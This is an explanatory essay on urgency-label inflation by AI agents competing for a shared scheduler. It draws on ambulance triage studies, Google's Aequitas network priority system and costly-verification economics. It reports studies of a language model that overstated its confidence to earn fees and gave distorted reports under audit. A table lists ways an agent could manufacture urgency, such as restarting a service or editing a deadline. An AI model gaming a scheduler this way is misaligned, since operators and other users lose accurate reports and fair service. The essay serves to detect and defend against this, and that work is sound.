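The top label carries information if requests that have it are urgent more often than requests that don't. The under-triage and over-triage rates don't show this. If all ten agents in the example mark everything "urgent", under-triage is zero because they miss no urgent requests, and over-triage is 80%, which is just the share of requests that are routine. In the Western Cape, 37.7% of priority 1 patients were urgent, compared with 15.3% of priority 2 patients, so the label carried some information but was a weak guide.

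Subtracting one rate from the other reduces the same comparison to a single number. Urgent patients got priority 1 in 53.7% of cases and non-urgent patients in 25.7%, a gap of 28 points. The gap is 100 points if every label is right, and zero if the labels are unrelated to urgency or if every request gets the same label.

### Four studies with the same formulas

Three other studies include enough counts to repeat the calculation. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) covers 6,416 ambulance dispatches around Tampere, Finland, in August 2021. Nicoletta and colleagues analysed 96,099 dispatches around Quebec City between 2021 and 2023. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* (Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,633 injured patients, but its rates are based on the 2,644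 with either minor or severe injuries.

| | Over-triage, % of top labels | Over-triage, % of non-urgent cases | Under-triage, % of low labels | Under-triage, % of urgent cases | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Cape | 62.3 | 25.7 | 15.3 | 46.3 | 28 |
| Finland | 70.6 | 29.5 | 3.1 | 15.5 | 55 |
| Quebec | 75.7 | 75.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 19 |
| Norway | 62.3 | 89.2 | 47.1 | 15.2 | −4 |

Salminen and colleagues report over-triage of 71%, and Nilsbakken and colleagues report 89% for Norwegian dispatchers, but the two teams divided by different totals. When both rates are calculated as a share of top labels, the Norwegian rate is lower. Nicoletta and colleagues print the formula that divides by non-urgent cases, but their reported rate matches the formula that divides by top labels. The two formulas happen to give similar rates for their data.

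The Finnish labels carried the most information of the four, even though seven in ten of the urgent labels were wrong. The share of top labels that are over-triaged is therefore a bad way to rank systems or agents.

The Norwegian gap is negative because patients with low priority were more often severely injured (47%) than those with high priority (38%). This doesn't show that dispatchers tended to give worse injuries lower priority, because most patients enter the trauma registry when a hospital calls out its trauma team or when their injuries are serious. Someone who got a low priority for a sprained wrist would usually be missing from the data. A log of agents' requests would be biased in the same way if it kept outcomes only for escalated requests. The operator also needs outcomes for a random sample of the requests that waited.

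An average across all requests can also hide kinds of request for which the label is useless. In Quebec, all 11,183 chest-pain calls got an urgent priority, and crews found about 30% of those patients unstable or potentially unstable. No urgent case was missed, but the label could not help a dispatcher with one ambulance choose between two chest-pain calls. In the Western Cape, dispatchers gave the lower priority to 97% of urgent patients with abdominal pain but only 6% of urgent patients with chest pain.

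### The dispute over combining levels

Quebec's dispatchers use scripted questions from the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), which has six levels, from OMEGA for the mildest calls up to ECHO. Quebec converts the MPDS codes into its own priority scale. Nicoletta and colleagues counted three of the five priorities on that scale (P0, P1 and P3) as urgent and the other two as non-urgent.

The organisation that maintains the MPDS objected. In *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) argue that the three levels are too different for a single over-triage rate to mean much. They also argue that a dispatcher assesses risk, and that a good outcome doesn't prove there was no risk. For example, a 50-year-old with chest pain and no other symptoms needs a prompt examination by a skilled crew, whatever the crew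 finds.

On the first point, the Quebec data partly support them. Crews judged 49% of P0 patients to be unstable or potentially so, compared with 32.5% at P1 and 14.1% at P3, and P3 made up almost half of the "urgent" calls. But Nicoletta and colleagues had already repeated their analysis without P3 and found that 66.2% of top labels were still over-triaged, and about half of the patients at P0, the highest priority, were stable.

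Levy and colleagues recorded how often crews gave a time-critical treatment in 1,715,612 American incidents handled with the MPDS. Their data show that the results depend heavily on the choice of cutoff.

| Level | Share of incidents | Time-critical treatment given |
|---|---|---|
| ECHO | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| DELTA | 27.1% | 10.2% |
| CHARLIE | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| BRAVO | 19.4% | 3.7% |
| ALPHA | 24.6% | 1.4% |
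| OMEGA | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The levels are in the right order, so they carry information. If only ECHO counts as urgent, 62% of top labels are over-triaged, but 87% of the patients who got time-critical treatment were at lower levels. If DELTA and CHARLIE also count as urgent, over-triage rises to 90% and the share of those patients at lower levels falls to 17%. Only the cutoff differs between the two calculations. A scheduler with four urgency levels should therefore calculate the share of urgent cases at each level before combining any of them.

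The designers also argue that the MPDS only sorts calls, while each ambulance service decides what to send. For the chest-pain patient above, the standard response is a single ambulance without lights and siren, so the code isn't a request for the fastest possible help. Scott and colleagues suggest that Quebec should have more than five kinds of response. They have a stake in this, but the distinction is fair, and many services seem to make little use of it. According to Jarvis, Johns and colleagues (2024), American crews use lights and sirens on 86% of responses, though fewer than 7% of incidents involve a time-critical treatment. If a scheduler serves its top two levels in the same way, that policy causes some of the over-triage it measures.

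### Why a high over-triage rate does not prove lying

When urgent cases are rare, even good labels produce a lot of over-triage. Suppose 5% of requests are urgent, and agents correctly label 90% of both urgent and routine requests. Out of 1,000 requests, 45 urgent ones and 95 routine ones get the top label, so 68% of top labels are over-triage even though every agent labeled honestly.

Caution pushes the rate up further. Suppose that treating an urgent case as routine costs $m$ and treating a routine case as urgent costs $c$. A labeller who thinks the probability of urgency is $p$ then does best to say "urgent" whenever

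$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for using the top label is a 10% chance that the request is urgent, and up to nine in ten of the top labels may prove unnecessary. Ambulance services choose thresholds like this. The medical directors in Levy and colleagues' study proposed that a type of call is unsafe to delay if more than 10% of such calls are time-critical, which implies that they would accept treating a type of call as urgent even when most of those calls could wait. Scott and Clawson compare accepting false alarms to putting in golf, where a ball hit too far is sometimes acceptable but one that stops short can never go in.

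Sometimes a form doesn't let people choose a lower priority. The Finnish dispatch system had none for "unspecific symptoms", so all 75 patients in that category got an urgent response, and 88% of them did not need it.

Matthew Booker of the University of Bristol reviewed 30 years of research on why people call ambulances for problems that a family doctor could treat. In Medical Xpress' *Study examines increase in calls to emergency services* (2015), he says these callers are usually genuinely worried and can find it difficult to tell how urgent their problem is. Researchers often label a call "inappropriate" only after a clinician has examined the patient, an examination the caller couldn't do.

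An AI agent may label too many tasks urgent without inflating its claims, either because its instructions treat any missed deadline as a disaster or because it doesn't know when its result is needed. The operator can reduce the ambiguity by defining the label, for example as "at least a 10% chance of serious loss if this waits an hour". Under that definition, an agent is inflating if it uses the label while privately estimating a 2% chance. An agent that estimates 15% is using the label correctly, even though most of its urgent labels may prove unnecessary.

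### Tests that separate strategy from error

Outcomes alone can't show what an agent believed, so Zhou and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and changed only the reward. An operator can vary other conditions in the same way. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because the operator can start two copies of an agent from the same state and change one thing between them.

**Changing the payoff.** *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) reports a second test of this kind, in which a language model earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. In one version, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, so it couldn't be mistaken about its ability. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never reported low confidence on tasks it had been told it would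 probably complete.

In another version, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and had to judge its own chances. It overstated its accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points when asked directly and 19.2 points when the fee was at stake, so about half of the overconfidence was present without the incentive. An operator who looked only at the 19.2-point figure would have attributed all of it to strategy.

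The reports also became less informative. The model was 28.5 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones without the fee, and 13.9 points more confident with it. So a user couldn't repair the reports by subtracting a fixed amount. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, in the version with known odds, 71% of the user's loss came from information that the reports no longer contained, which the user couldn't recover by being more sceptical.

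The model's bluffing did not always follow the payoff closely. The researchers tried 100 combinations of the user's trust and the weight on future fees, and in 36 of them the user would have refused the task whatever the model reported. In at least 11 of these 36, the model still bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks. Some of its bluffing may therefore be habit, which a payoff test can misclassify as honest error.

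An agent that shows restraint in a payoff test may also just not have worked out that inflating would benefit it, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggested. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports under two audit policies. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly followed the payoffs, hiding information under one policy and telling the truth under the other. When they had only a description of the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often. The test is therefore worth running twice, once with agents' normal instructions and once with the gain from a top label spelled out. The first run estimates how much agents inflate now, and the second gives some idea of what they might do once they understand the queue better.

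Comparing an agent's labels at different levels of congestion can help reveal inflation. A false label gains nothing when the queue is empty, so an agent that labels 20% of its requests "urgent" in quiet hours and 60% in busy ones may be inflating. But an outage that fills the queue may also make everyone's requests more urgent. A request can also become more urgent because it has waited, as Nicoletta and colleagues point out about patients.

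An honest agent's urgency label can depend on the length of the queue. A report due in an hour can safely wait five minutes but not two hours, so an agent that knows the queue is long has good reason to call it urgent. The operator should instead ask how much would be lost if the request waited a fixed time, such as one hour, because the honest answer doesn't depend on the queue. To test for inflation, the operator can then ask copies of the agent this question about the same request, with one copy facing an empty queue and the other a full one.

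Small differences take many requests to detect. An operator needs about 290 independent requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of urgent labels, at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing copies of an agent on the same requests should reduce that number. A test on live traffic may need more, because agents that share a model tend to make the same choices. An agent that marks everything "urgent" whether the queue is full or empty will pass this test at any sample size, and the operator can detect it only by comparing its labels with outcomes.

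**One test varies who sees the label.** One copy of the agent attaches its label to the request, where the scheduler will act on it. Another copy records its estimate in a log the scheduler never reads. If the two differ by more than repeated answers to the same question normally do, the audience is affecting the report. The answers should come from separate copies because an agent that has just written "routine" may repeat it to be consistent. The log must also have no effect on service, or agents that learn it does will inflate their answers there too.

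One way to test urgency labels is to give agents better information, which should reduce honest error but gives an inflating agent no reason to stop. *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls*, a randomised trial, compares dispatchers who can see the patient on video with dispatchers who only have the telephone. Its main outcome is the share of ambulances they send at the highest urgency, and its other outcomes include how often the crew agrees with the dispatcher. An operator could run a similar test by telling some copies of an agent the real deadline and the consequences of missing it. If their urgent labels then become rarer and more accurate, the agents were mostly guessing, and the simplest remedy is to tell them the deadline.

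## Setting priority from observable facts

A scheduler can keep agents from inflating urgency labels by asking instead for facts that bear on urgency, such as whether a live service is down or when a report is due, and using a fixed rule to turn the answers into a priority. An agent can still lie about these facts, but people can check them against records, which they can't do with a claim that a request is "very urgent". Often the scheduler can look up the facts itself. Emergency services have the most experience with this method.

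### A scripted emergency call

Callers to England's National Health Service (NHS) often speak first to someone with no clinical qualification, who reads questions from a screen. Many of these calls use software called NHS Pathways. Half of England's ambulance services use it, and it supports the assessment of more than 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*.

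NHS Pathways' *How it works* sets out the order of a call. The first questions are about consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting. The caller can also name one of a few well-known emergencies at this stage, such as a heart attack or a stroke. If an answer is serious enough, the software sends an ambulance and the questions stop. Otherwise, the call handler picks an area on a drawing of the body and asks for the main or worst symptom. Each answer then determines the next question, until the software selects a type of care and a time limit for it. A clinician can take over when no single symptom stands out or the call becomes too complex. Because the most serious questions come first, the length of the interview gives some indication of how serious the problem is. The NHS tells people who use the online version that more questions probably mean a less serious problem.

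The MPDS, the script that Quebec's dispatchers use, works similarly. The call-taker first establishes whether the patient is awake and breathing, then asks more precise questions. Fraizer explains in *Completely Alert?* that the two most common are whether the patient is completely alert and whether they are breathing normally.

Scott and Clawson show how a caller's answers determine the priority level, which the caller never chooses. A patient of 35 or over who has chest pain, breathes normally and has no other heart symptom gets the code 10-C-3, where C stands for CHARLIE. If the patient is also clammy or changing colour, or has had a heart attack before, the code starts with 10-D, for DELTA, and the accepted response is an ambulance with lights and siren. The same answer can lead to a higher level for one condition than for another. "Not alert" puts a diabetic patient at CHARLIE, since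 a crew can often reverse low blood sugar on the spot, but it puts a patient with a suspected head injury at DELTA.

### A hospital triage scale

Hospital staff can measure some of the facts themselves because the patient is in front of them. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* (Pather, Mash and van Hoving, 2025) describes the South African Triage Scale, which a trained nurse applies in two steps. The nurse first looks for signs that place a patient directly in a colour group.

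| Colour | Examples of signs | Target time to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Not breathing, cardiac arrest, low blood sugar | Immediately |
| Orange | Chest pain, altered consciousness | 10 minutes |
| Yellow | Abdominal pain, controlled bleeding | 1 hour |
| Green | None of the listed signs, and a low score | 4 hours |

The nurse then adds up a score from the patient's mobility, breathing rate, heart rate, temperature, level of consciousness and any injury. A score of up to 2 leaves the patient green, 3 or 4 means yellow, 5 or 6 means orange, and anything higher means red. This second step can catch a patient who reports no alarming symptoms but has a racing heart.

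Patients can fake some of the items in the score, though hardly their temperature. Pather and colleagues interviewed 20 senior clinicians at 15 hospitals and health centres. One described patients who arrive slumped in a wheelchair, unwilling to talk, then get up and move to an ordinary chair once the nurse has ranked them. Mobility counts towards the score and is probably the easiest of the six items to fake. The interviews don't show how common such faking is.

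A rule of this kind also doesn't add capacity. A clinician at one of the hospitals estimated that orange patients waited two to four hours on average instead of ten minutes, and that green patients often waited more than 16 hours. Patients gain more by appearing orange as the green queue gets longer.

### Where the questions fail

Scripted questions work badly when the person answering them doesn't know the answers. Booker, Shaw and colleagues, in *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, analysed recordings of 48 British emergency calls that used the scripted Medical Priority Dispatch System. All 48 ended with an ambulance going to a problem that a family doctor could probably have handled. The study deliberately left out calls that went well, so the recordings can show how a script fails but not how often.

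In one call, a relative had to say whether the patient had fainted or nearly fainted. He didn't know, because she had only just arrived at his house. The call-taker had him ask her, and she said she felt weak and dizzy. He tried "no", then, after a silence, said she had been close to it. The call-taker asked whether she had nearly fainted, he said yes, and the software sent an ambulance. The patient had a flare-up of a chronic pain condition. Nobody lied, but the form had no option for "dizzy", and the pressure to finish it led to a more urgent answer than the one she gave.

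In another call, a woman's relative was asked whether she was shaking as if in a fit or as if she was cold. He said it could be both and that he was no medical person. Either-or questions like this repeatedly caused trouble, and Booker and colleagues note that in 31 of the 48 cases the caller was not the patient. An agent that reports on its user's needs is in the same position as those callers. If a form asks whether a delay will cause "data loss or service interruption", an agent that doesn't know has to guess, and guessing "yes" gets it served.

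Callers also argued that their calls were urgent, though nobody had asked about urgency. They described symptoms in extreme terms, such as a girlfriend in a "hell of a state", and listed the other places they had tried, including an out-of-hours doctor who wouldn't come and a psychiatrist with no appointment for a week. Booker and colleagues interpret this as how worried people show that a call is legitimate. Most of what callers added did not fit any box on the form. This is one of the strengths of a script, because a good story doesn't raise a call's priority unless it contains a listed fact.

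An experiment in France suggests what can happen when the person deciding has more freedom. In *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance* (Boidron, Boudenia and colleagues, 2016), 34 physicians and 50 operators without medical training took a simulated call from a father whose small child had just had a fever convulsion, a case that didn't need an emergency ambulance. The words were the same in every call, but software made the father's voice slightly deeper in half of the calls and slightly higher in the rest. Physicians sent a high-priority vehicle in 88% of the calls with the deeper voice and 41% of those with the higher one, while operators sent one in 29% and 25%. The study shows that skilled people can respond to something with no bearing on need. It doesn't show that a script would have protected the physicians, because both groups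 chose their own questions, and this discretion evidently didn't mislead the operators. A language model that ranks requests by reading agents' written justifications might have similar weaknesses, and an agent could find them by trial and error.

A single word can also be enough to get priority. In *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of Patients with Stroke (RECEPTS)*, researchers made 520 simulated calls to receptionists at family doctors' practices, who sent 69% of them for an immediate clinical response. When callers described an unusual, hard-to-recognise kind of stroke but used the word "stroke", 48 of 52 got that response. Calls with none of the widely taught signs, which concern the face, arms and speech, were far less likely to get it than calls with all three. NHS Pathways accepts named conditions early because callers who name them are often right. That holds only while people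 who say "stroke" mostly believe it. Agents that can read the scheduler's rules, or learn from which requests went first, would quickly find such a word.

Following the script exactly can waste ambulances. Dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* said that they send ambulances they consider unnecessary because the protocol requires it, and that they follow the protocol partly because it protects them if somebody complains.

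### Google's race to the top

Programs in Google's data centres send one another requests over a shared network, and the priority of those requests is open to negotiation. Each request travels in one of several classes, and when a link is full, the switches give each class a fixed share of it. Google's three main classes have weights of 8, 4 and 1, so if all three have traffic waiting, they get about 61.5%, 30.8% and 7.7% of the link.

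Developers tended to ask for a higher class after an overload had made their requests too slow, and they often got it. *Aequitas* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls the result a "race to the top". Each upgrade made sense for the team that asked, but it added traffic to the top class and slowed the requests already there. Records covering about two years show traffic shifting into the higher classes. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed the traffic, 44% of "best-effort" requests, such as background backups, were travelling in the top class, while 17.3% of "performance-critical" requests, such as those a person is waiting for, were not.

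The labels lost their meaning even though the developers may have believed that they needed the better class, so this is not quite priority inflation as defined earlier. One large internal customer later told the engineers that it had chosen its settings by trial and error.

One problem was that a priority class often covered a whole application, so if a business-critical application had the top class, its backups did too. Buckley, Pazhooheshy and colleagues (2025) found in *Learnings from Deploying Network QoS Alignment to Application Priorities for Storage Services* that most jobs on three storage systems sent only one kind of request, but the few that sent several kinds accounted for most of the traffic. The same is probably true of AI agents. A coding agent may send an urgent fix and a routine clean-up within the same minute, so a single priority for the agent will be wrong for one of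 them.

### A fixed class for each kind of request

Google's remedy, Aequitas, takes the choice of network class away from developers, so a team can no longer get faster service by asking for another class. Its first phase puts performance-critical requests in the top class, non-critical ones (mostly bulk storage work) in the middle, and best-effort ones in the lowest.

The first rollout covered traffic to and from the systems that physically store Google's data. The share of requests in the wrong class fell from as much as 80% to almost none. In a random sample of 50 clusters (groups of machines that share a network), the network delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed fell by 10% on average. This delay fell by 53% in the most improved cluster and rose slightly in a few others.

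Buckley and colleagues followed Aequitas as it spread to storage services that other teams use directly. The cleanest evidence comes from a customer that produced more than half of one busy cluster's traffic, because Aequitas handled a random half of that customer's requests and left the rest alone. The team reports differences in standard deviations to keep the actual times secret. With Aequitas, the slowest-1% delay was 3.9 standard deviations lower for performance-critical requests, which made up about a tenth of the customer's traffic. It was 1.0 standard deviations higher for best-effort requests and 0.4 higher for non-critical ones. For those last two groups, the total time to complete a request, which also includes the servers' work, hardly changed.

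A code change accidentally switched Aequitas off for a large query service, which allowed another comparison. The team took measurements for four days before switching it back on and for another four days a week later. The figures below describe the hourly values of the slowest-1% delay.

| Kind of request | Change in average | Change in worst hour | Change in variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-critical | −3.8% | −36.5% | −70.0% |
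| Non-critical | +16.2% | −68.9% | −68.6% |

The averages moved modestly in opposite directions. Predictability improved more, as the bad hours became much less bad for both. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so this comparison is weaker than the random one.

Aequitas doesn't derive priority entirely from facts that the network can observe. The application states the kind of request when it calls the storage system. That statement already affected which requests an overloaded server handled first, and it now sets the network class as well, so a developer has more reason to call everything performance-critical. One user's performance-critical traffic grew fivefold during the rollout, which Buckley and colleagues mention only as an obstacle to measurement and don't explain. Relabelling could explain the increase, but so could a growing business. Their design also lets the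 rule that sets the class use any other information attached to a request, so an operator could base the class on something the sender doesn't control.

Zhang and colleagues designed a second phase to limit the damage from relabelling. Each sending machine measures how long its requests take. While delays stay within the target, it gradually raises the proportion of top-class requests it admits, and each time a request misses the target, it lowers that proportion. The rest travel in the lowest class, and the application is notified. In simulations, applications put between 25% and 60% of their traffic in the top class, and the system admitted 23% to 26% regardless of that share. When one sender submitted 40% of its traffic as top-class and another submitted 80%, each got about 20%.

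Under this scheme, a sender that labels everything critical gets no more top-class traffic than one that labels half as much. Because the system picks at random among the labelled requests, some of the sender's own urgent requests also end up in the lowest class. The sender therefore has reason to save the label for requests that need it. However, the production results in both papers come from the first phase.

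### When a lower class is faster

In an overloaded network, a higher class was sometimes no faster than a lower one, although developers assumed it always would be. Speed depends on a class's share of the link relative to the traffic it carries. Buckley and colleagues give an example in which the top class has 60% of the capacity and carries 70 gigabits per second, while a low class has 10% and carries 5. A customer with 20 gigabits per second in the top class and 0.1 in the low one moves 1 gigabit per second to the low class. By their formula, the customer's share of the link's total capacity rises from about 17.3% to 18.4%.

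This also happened in practice. One customer had sent all its requests in the middle class, in a cluster where that class carried 10.7 times as much traffic as the lowest class but had only four times the weight. When Aequitas moved a random half of the customer's best-effort requests to the lowest class, their slowest-1% delay was lower on average, and varied less, than that of the half that stayed. After the full rollout, network delay for the customer's non-critical requests, which had been in the right class all along, fell by 31% because other traffic had left that class.

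A lower-priority label can be faster only where each class has a guaranteed share. In the ten-agent example, the scheduler serves every request labelled "urgent" before any other, so the lower label is never faster. Zhang and colleagues say that such strict ordering gives developers a "perverse incentive" to mark everything critical. A scheduler for AI agents could reserve some slots for routine requests and publish the current wait in each class. Agents would then sometimes do better with the lower label, and the top class would become less attractive as it filled up, but an urgent request would occasionally wait while a routine one went ahead.

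### Persuading teams to accept a downgrade

The code was a small part of the work. Buckley and colleagues write that "by far, the most challenging aspect" was convincing customers and the teams that run the storage systems to accept a lower class for some requests. Many users had set their own classes and measured their own response times. Some had tuned the settings carefully, so a downgrade could make them miss a target they had been meeting.

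The engineers therefore started with individual customers, applied the rule to a fraction of each one's requests, and watched the results before going further. Where customers could see the traffic, the change ran on the customer's side, so that their own tools showed the class that the network used. This took longer because some customers' jobs ran for months and picked up the new code only when they finished. The rollout lasted several years and remained incomplete. On Spanner, one of Google's large databases, about 72% of requests were in the right class by the time of the 2025 paper. Some customers had negotiated complicated arrangements with other teams, and Aequitas did not yet cover them.

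A company that introduces a fixed rule before its agents have acquired habits and privileges would avoid much of this. If its queue is already full of "urgent" labels, Google's method of testing on a random half of the requests is worth copying, since it gives each team evidence about its own work. The method was easier for Google to use because every team belonged to the same company. If competing firms share a queue, those facing a downgrade may leave.

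### When the requester controls the fact

A priority rule based on facts can fail even when every statement is true, if requesters can bring about the facts it relies on. For example, since October 2018, the United States has ranked adults waiting for heart transplants in six levels of urgency instead of three, based partly on the treatment they are receiving. Patients in shock who are on a balloon pump, a temporary device in the main artery that helps the heart move blood, can qualify for the second-highest level. Stable patients with a long-term implanted pump usually rank fourth.

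Treatment is an imperfect basis for priority because the doctors who choose it also want a heart for their patient. Hospitals do record treatment, and invasive treatment carries risks that should discourage doctors from giving it to people who don't need it. After 2018, balloon pumps became much more common among patients awaiting a transplant. Hospitals also made more use of exceptions, which allow a patient to rank higher than the written criteria would.

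Both changes could be medically justified. A balloon pump is a short-term measure and a poor choice for someone who faces months of waiting. If the new rules bring a heart within days or weeks, the pump becomes a reasonable way to keep the patient alive, and it can spare them an operation to implant a long-term one. The rules also require evidence of shock, so a pump alone is not supposed to be enough. Exceptions can be justified because no list of criteria can describe every patient in danger.

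But a balloon pump can cause bleeding and damage blood vessels, and a patient who would have managed on drugs bears that risk only to gain a better place. Both explanations predict an increase in pump use, so the number of pumps can't show which is right. Comparing patients' heart function just before treatment would be more informative. If doctors now use pumps on patients who are less ill than those who received them under the old rules, rank is probably influencing the choice. Even then, a check of the records would find nothing wrong, because these doctors, unlike those who falsified data to get patients a liver, would have recorded nothing untrue.

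### Facts that a scheduler for AI agents could use

AI agents pose a corresponding danger because they can change the systems they report on. An agent that fixes servers can usually also restart them. If requests about failed services go first, such an agent could cause a brief failure and then report it truthfully. The table lists some facts that a scheduler might use, how an agent could manufacture each one, and a version that is harder to influence. These are inferences from the human and network cases and still need testing with agents.

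| Fact | How an agent could manufacture it | A version that is harder to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Enter a date itself, or talk its user into an earlier one | A date that a person set before the agent began the task |
| Tasks blocked | Split its work into many small tasks that wait for one another | Only tasks that belong to other agents or people |
| User waiting | Ask the user a needless question, or keep a session open | Time since the user's own last request |
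| Service down | Restart or overload the service | A reading from separate monitoring, with a log of recent changes |
| Failed attempts | Send requests that it expects to fail | Time since the first request |

For each fact, the operator should check who can write to the source the scheduler reads. A deadline in a project calendar is good evidence if only people can edit the calendar, but if the agent can edit it too, the deadline is just another urgency label the agent can set. The last row matters because a rule that favours repeated failures would reward agents for flooding queues, which they already do when it benefits them, as in Anthropic's experiment.

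Ranking requests by the number of tasks they hold up can produce the wrong order. An agent that has divided its work into 40 steps, perhaps for good engineering reasons, will outrank one with a single large job for a whole department. The MPDS avoids a similar mistake by giving the same answer a different weight in different circumstances. A scheduler could likewise treat one blocked release as more serious than 40 blocked formatting checks.

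The operator also has to decide how much of the rule to reveal. Publishing it lets every agent see which facts to fake, but teams can't plan around a secret rule or point out its mistakes, and agents may work it out anyway by watching which requests go first. It seems safer to publish the rule and base it on facts that agents can't create or alter, because it still works after the agents have learned it.

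### Urgent requests with no visible mark

Some cases are urgent for reasons that a rule can't detect. A customer may be about to cancel a contract, or an agent may have noticed an odd pattern in a log that nobody has defined as an incident. One clinician interviewed by Pather and colleagues recalled a young patient with abdominal cramps who was ranked green, gave up waiting and went to a private doctor. The patient was dead on arrival back at the hospital the same day.

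People who understate their problem are at risk for the same reason. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* describes a man with severe abdominal pain who suggested on the telephone that he might just be constipated, and who was later admitted to hospital with a gallstone. Uncertainty can also raise a call's priority. In *Difficult calls to emergency medical dispatch centres*, 17.6% of 27,805 calls were potentially difficult, often because the symptoms were vague, and these calls were more likely than average to get an ambulance with lights and siren. The researchers suggest that the nurses who took them preferred to be safe. A strict rule for agents won't favour caution in unclear cases unless someone writes that into it.

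Suppose the scheduler in the ten-agent example ignores labels and looks for a visible mark, such as a failing health check. Three quarters of urgent requests have the mark, and so do 5% of routine ones. Marked requests go first, and the scheduler chooses at random among the others. The four early slots are then worth about 20.9 units an hour, compared with 23.7 when every agent is honest and 14.4 when every agent says "urgent". Using the mark therefore recovers about 69% of the value lost to inflation, as long as agents can't manufacture the mark.

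The remaining loss falls on the small group of urgent requests without the mark. They go early only 26% of the time, compared with 40% if every agent had inflated, so the rule leaves them worse off. Urgent requests with the mark go early 98% of the time, the same as under universal honesty. An operator who looks only at total output would see a large improvement and miss the harm to urgent requests without the mark.

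Adding more facts to the rule reduces the number of cases it handles badly but never eliminates them, and each new fact is another that an agent could fake. Systems usually deal with these cases by allowing exceptions. NHS Pathways hands difficult calls to a clinician, and American hospitals can ask for a higher rank than the criteria give. But an exception lets a requester argue for its own urgency again, so its value depends on whether someone examines the argument before granting the exception.

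## Checking a claim before it is served

*Verification* means checking an urgency claim before the scheduler grants the resource. It is the most direct defence against false claims, because an agent gains nothing by calling a request urgent if the check shows that it can wait. But checking takes time and money, and it also delays honest requests. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much of the loss from false claims it can recover and how often the checker is wrong.

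### What a check may cost

In the ten-agent example, the four early slots are worth 23.7 units an hour when every label is honest and 14.4 when every agent says "urgent", so checks can recover at most about 9.3 units an hour. A scheduler that checks all ten claims therefore produces a net gain only if each check uses up less than about 0.93 units of value. Stopping once four claims have passed would still take 9.8 checks an hour on average, because fewer than four requests are urgent in 88% of hours.

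The limit of 0.93 units a check has to cover delay as well as the work of checking. If waiting for the check takes away one of the 10 units each urgent request gains from going early, the pool loses about 1.96 units an hour, because about 1.96 urgent requests go early each hour. That leaves at most 0.73 units a check for everything else.

Checkers also make mistakes. The table below covers a case in which all ten agents say "urgent". The scheduler first serves the claims that pass the check, then fills any remaining early slots at random from those that fail.

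| Checker | Pool, units per hour | Break-even cost of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 23.7 | 0.93 |
| Rejects 10% of urgent requests | 22.6 | 0.82 |
| Rejects 25% of urgent requests | 21.1 | 0.67 |
| Rejects 10% of urgent requests and passes 20% of routine ones | 21.2 | 0.68 |

Even a checker that wrongly rejects a quarter of urgent requests is better than none if checking uses few resources. However, the urgent requests it rejects are worse off. If it rejects 10% of urgent requests, those requests go early only 27% of the time, compared with 40% without a checker.

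These figures assume that agents keep inflating their claims however often the scheduler catches them. But if a rejected claim goes to the back of the queue, behind every request labelled "routine", an agent with a routine request does better to label it honestly, because it still has a 25.5% chance of going early. On average, only two agents an hour would then claim urgency, so the 9.3 units would have to cover two checks instead of ten, and each check could use up to about 4.6 units. Whether a check is worthwhile can therefore depend on whether agents respond to the rule.

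Sending rejected claims to the back deters lying only if the checker catches most false claims. A false claim that gets through goes early 98% of the time, so an agent with a routine request gains by lying if the checker passes more than about 26% of false claims. The penalty also makes it more harmful to wrongly reject an urgent request, because that request would then almost never go early.

Checks can also use up the resource they are meant to protect. Suppose the agents are competing for the attention of the person who checks their claims. If ten checks take as long as one early slot, the pool gets 20.7 units an hour. If they take as long as two slots, it gets 16.1, and if they take as long as three, it gets 9.1, well below the 14.4 it would get with no checks. A reviewer who has to read ten long justifications before approving anything could easily take that long.

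### Checking only the strongest claim

Economists have worked out which claims to check when checks are expensive. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider someone with a single item to give away, such as a grant or a job slot. Every candidate wants it, and each knows privately how much good it would do if they got it. The giver can't charge for the item but can pay to learn the truth about any candidate.

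The best rule provably has a simple form. The giver chooses one candidate as the "favoured agent" and sets a threshold. If no other candidate reports a value above the threshold, the favoured agent gets the item and nobody is checked. Otherwise, the giver checks whoever reports the highest value and hands over the item only if the report is true. If some candidates cost more to check than others, the giver subtracts each candidate's checking cost from their reported value before making these comparisons.

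Suppose three agents, A, B and C, want one early slot. Each one's true urgency is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a check costs 1.8, and A is the favoured agent. The best threshold $t^*$ for B's and C's reports solves

$$E(t) = E(\max\{t, t^*\}) - c,$$

where $t$ is A's urgency, $c$ is the cost of a check and $E$ means the average. The left side is the value of giving A the slot without looking, which is 5. The right side is the value of paying for a check and serving the more urgent of A and a rival at the threshold. The two are equal when the threshold is 6.

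If B reports 4 and C reports 5, A gets the slot unchecked. If C reports 8 and A reports 3, the scheduler checks C. Under this rule, a slot is worth 6.02 on average after deductions for checks, compared with 5.70 if the scheduler always checked the highest claim and 5 if it never checked. The rule does better than always checking because it skips the check in the 36% of cases where neither B nor C reports more than 6.

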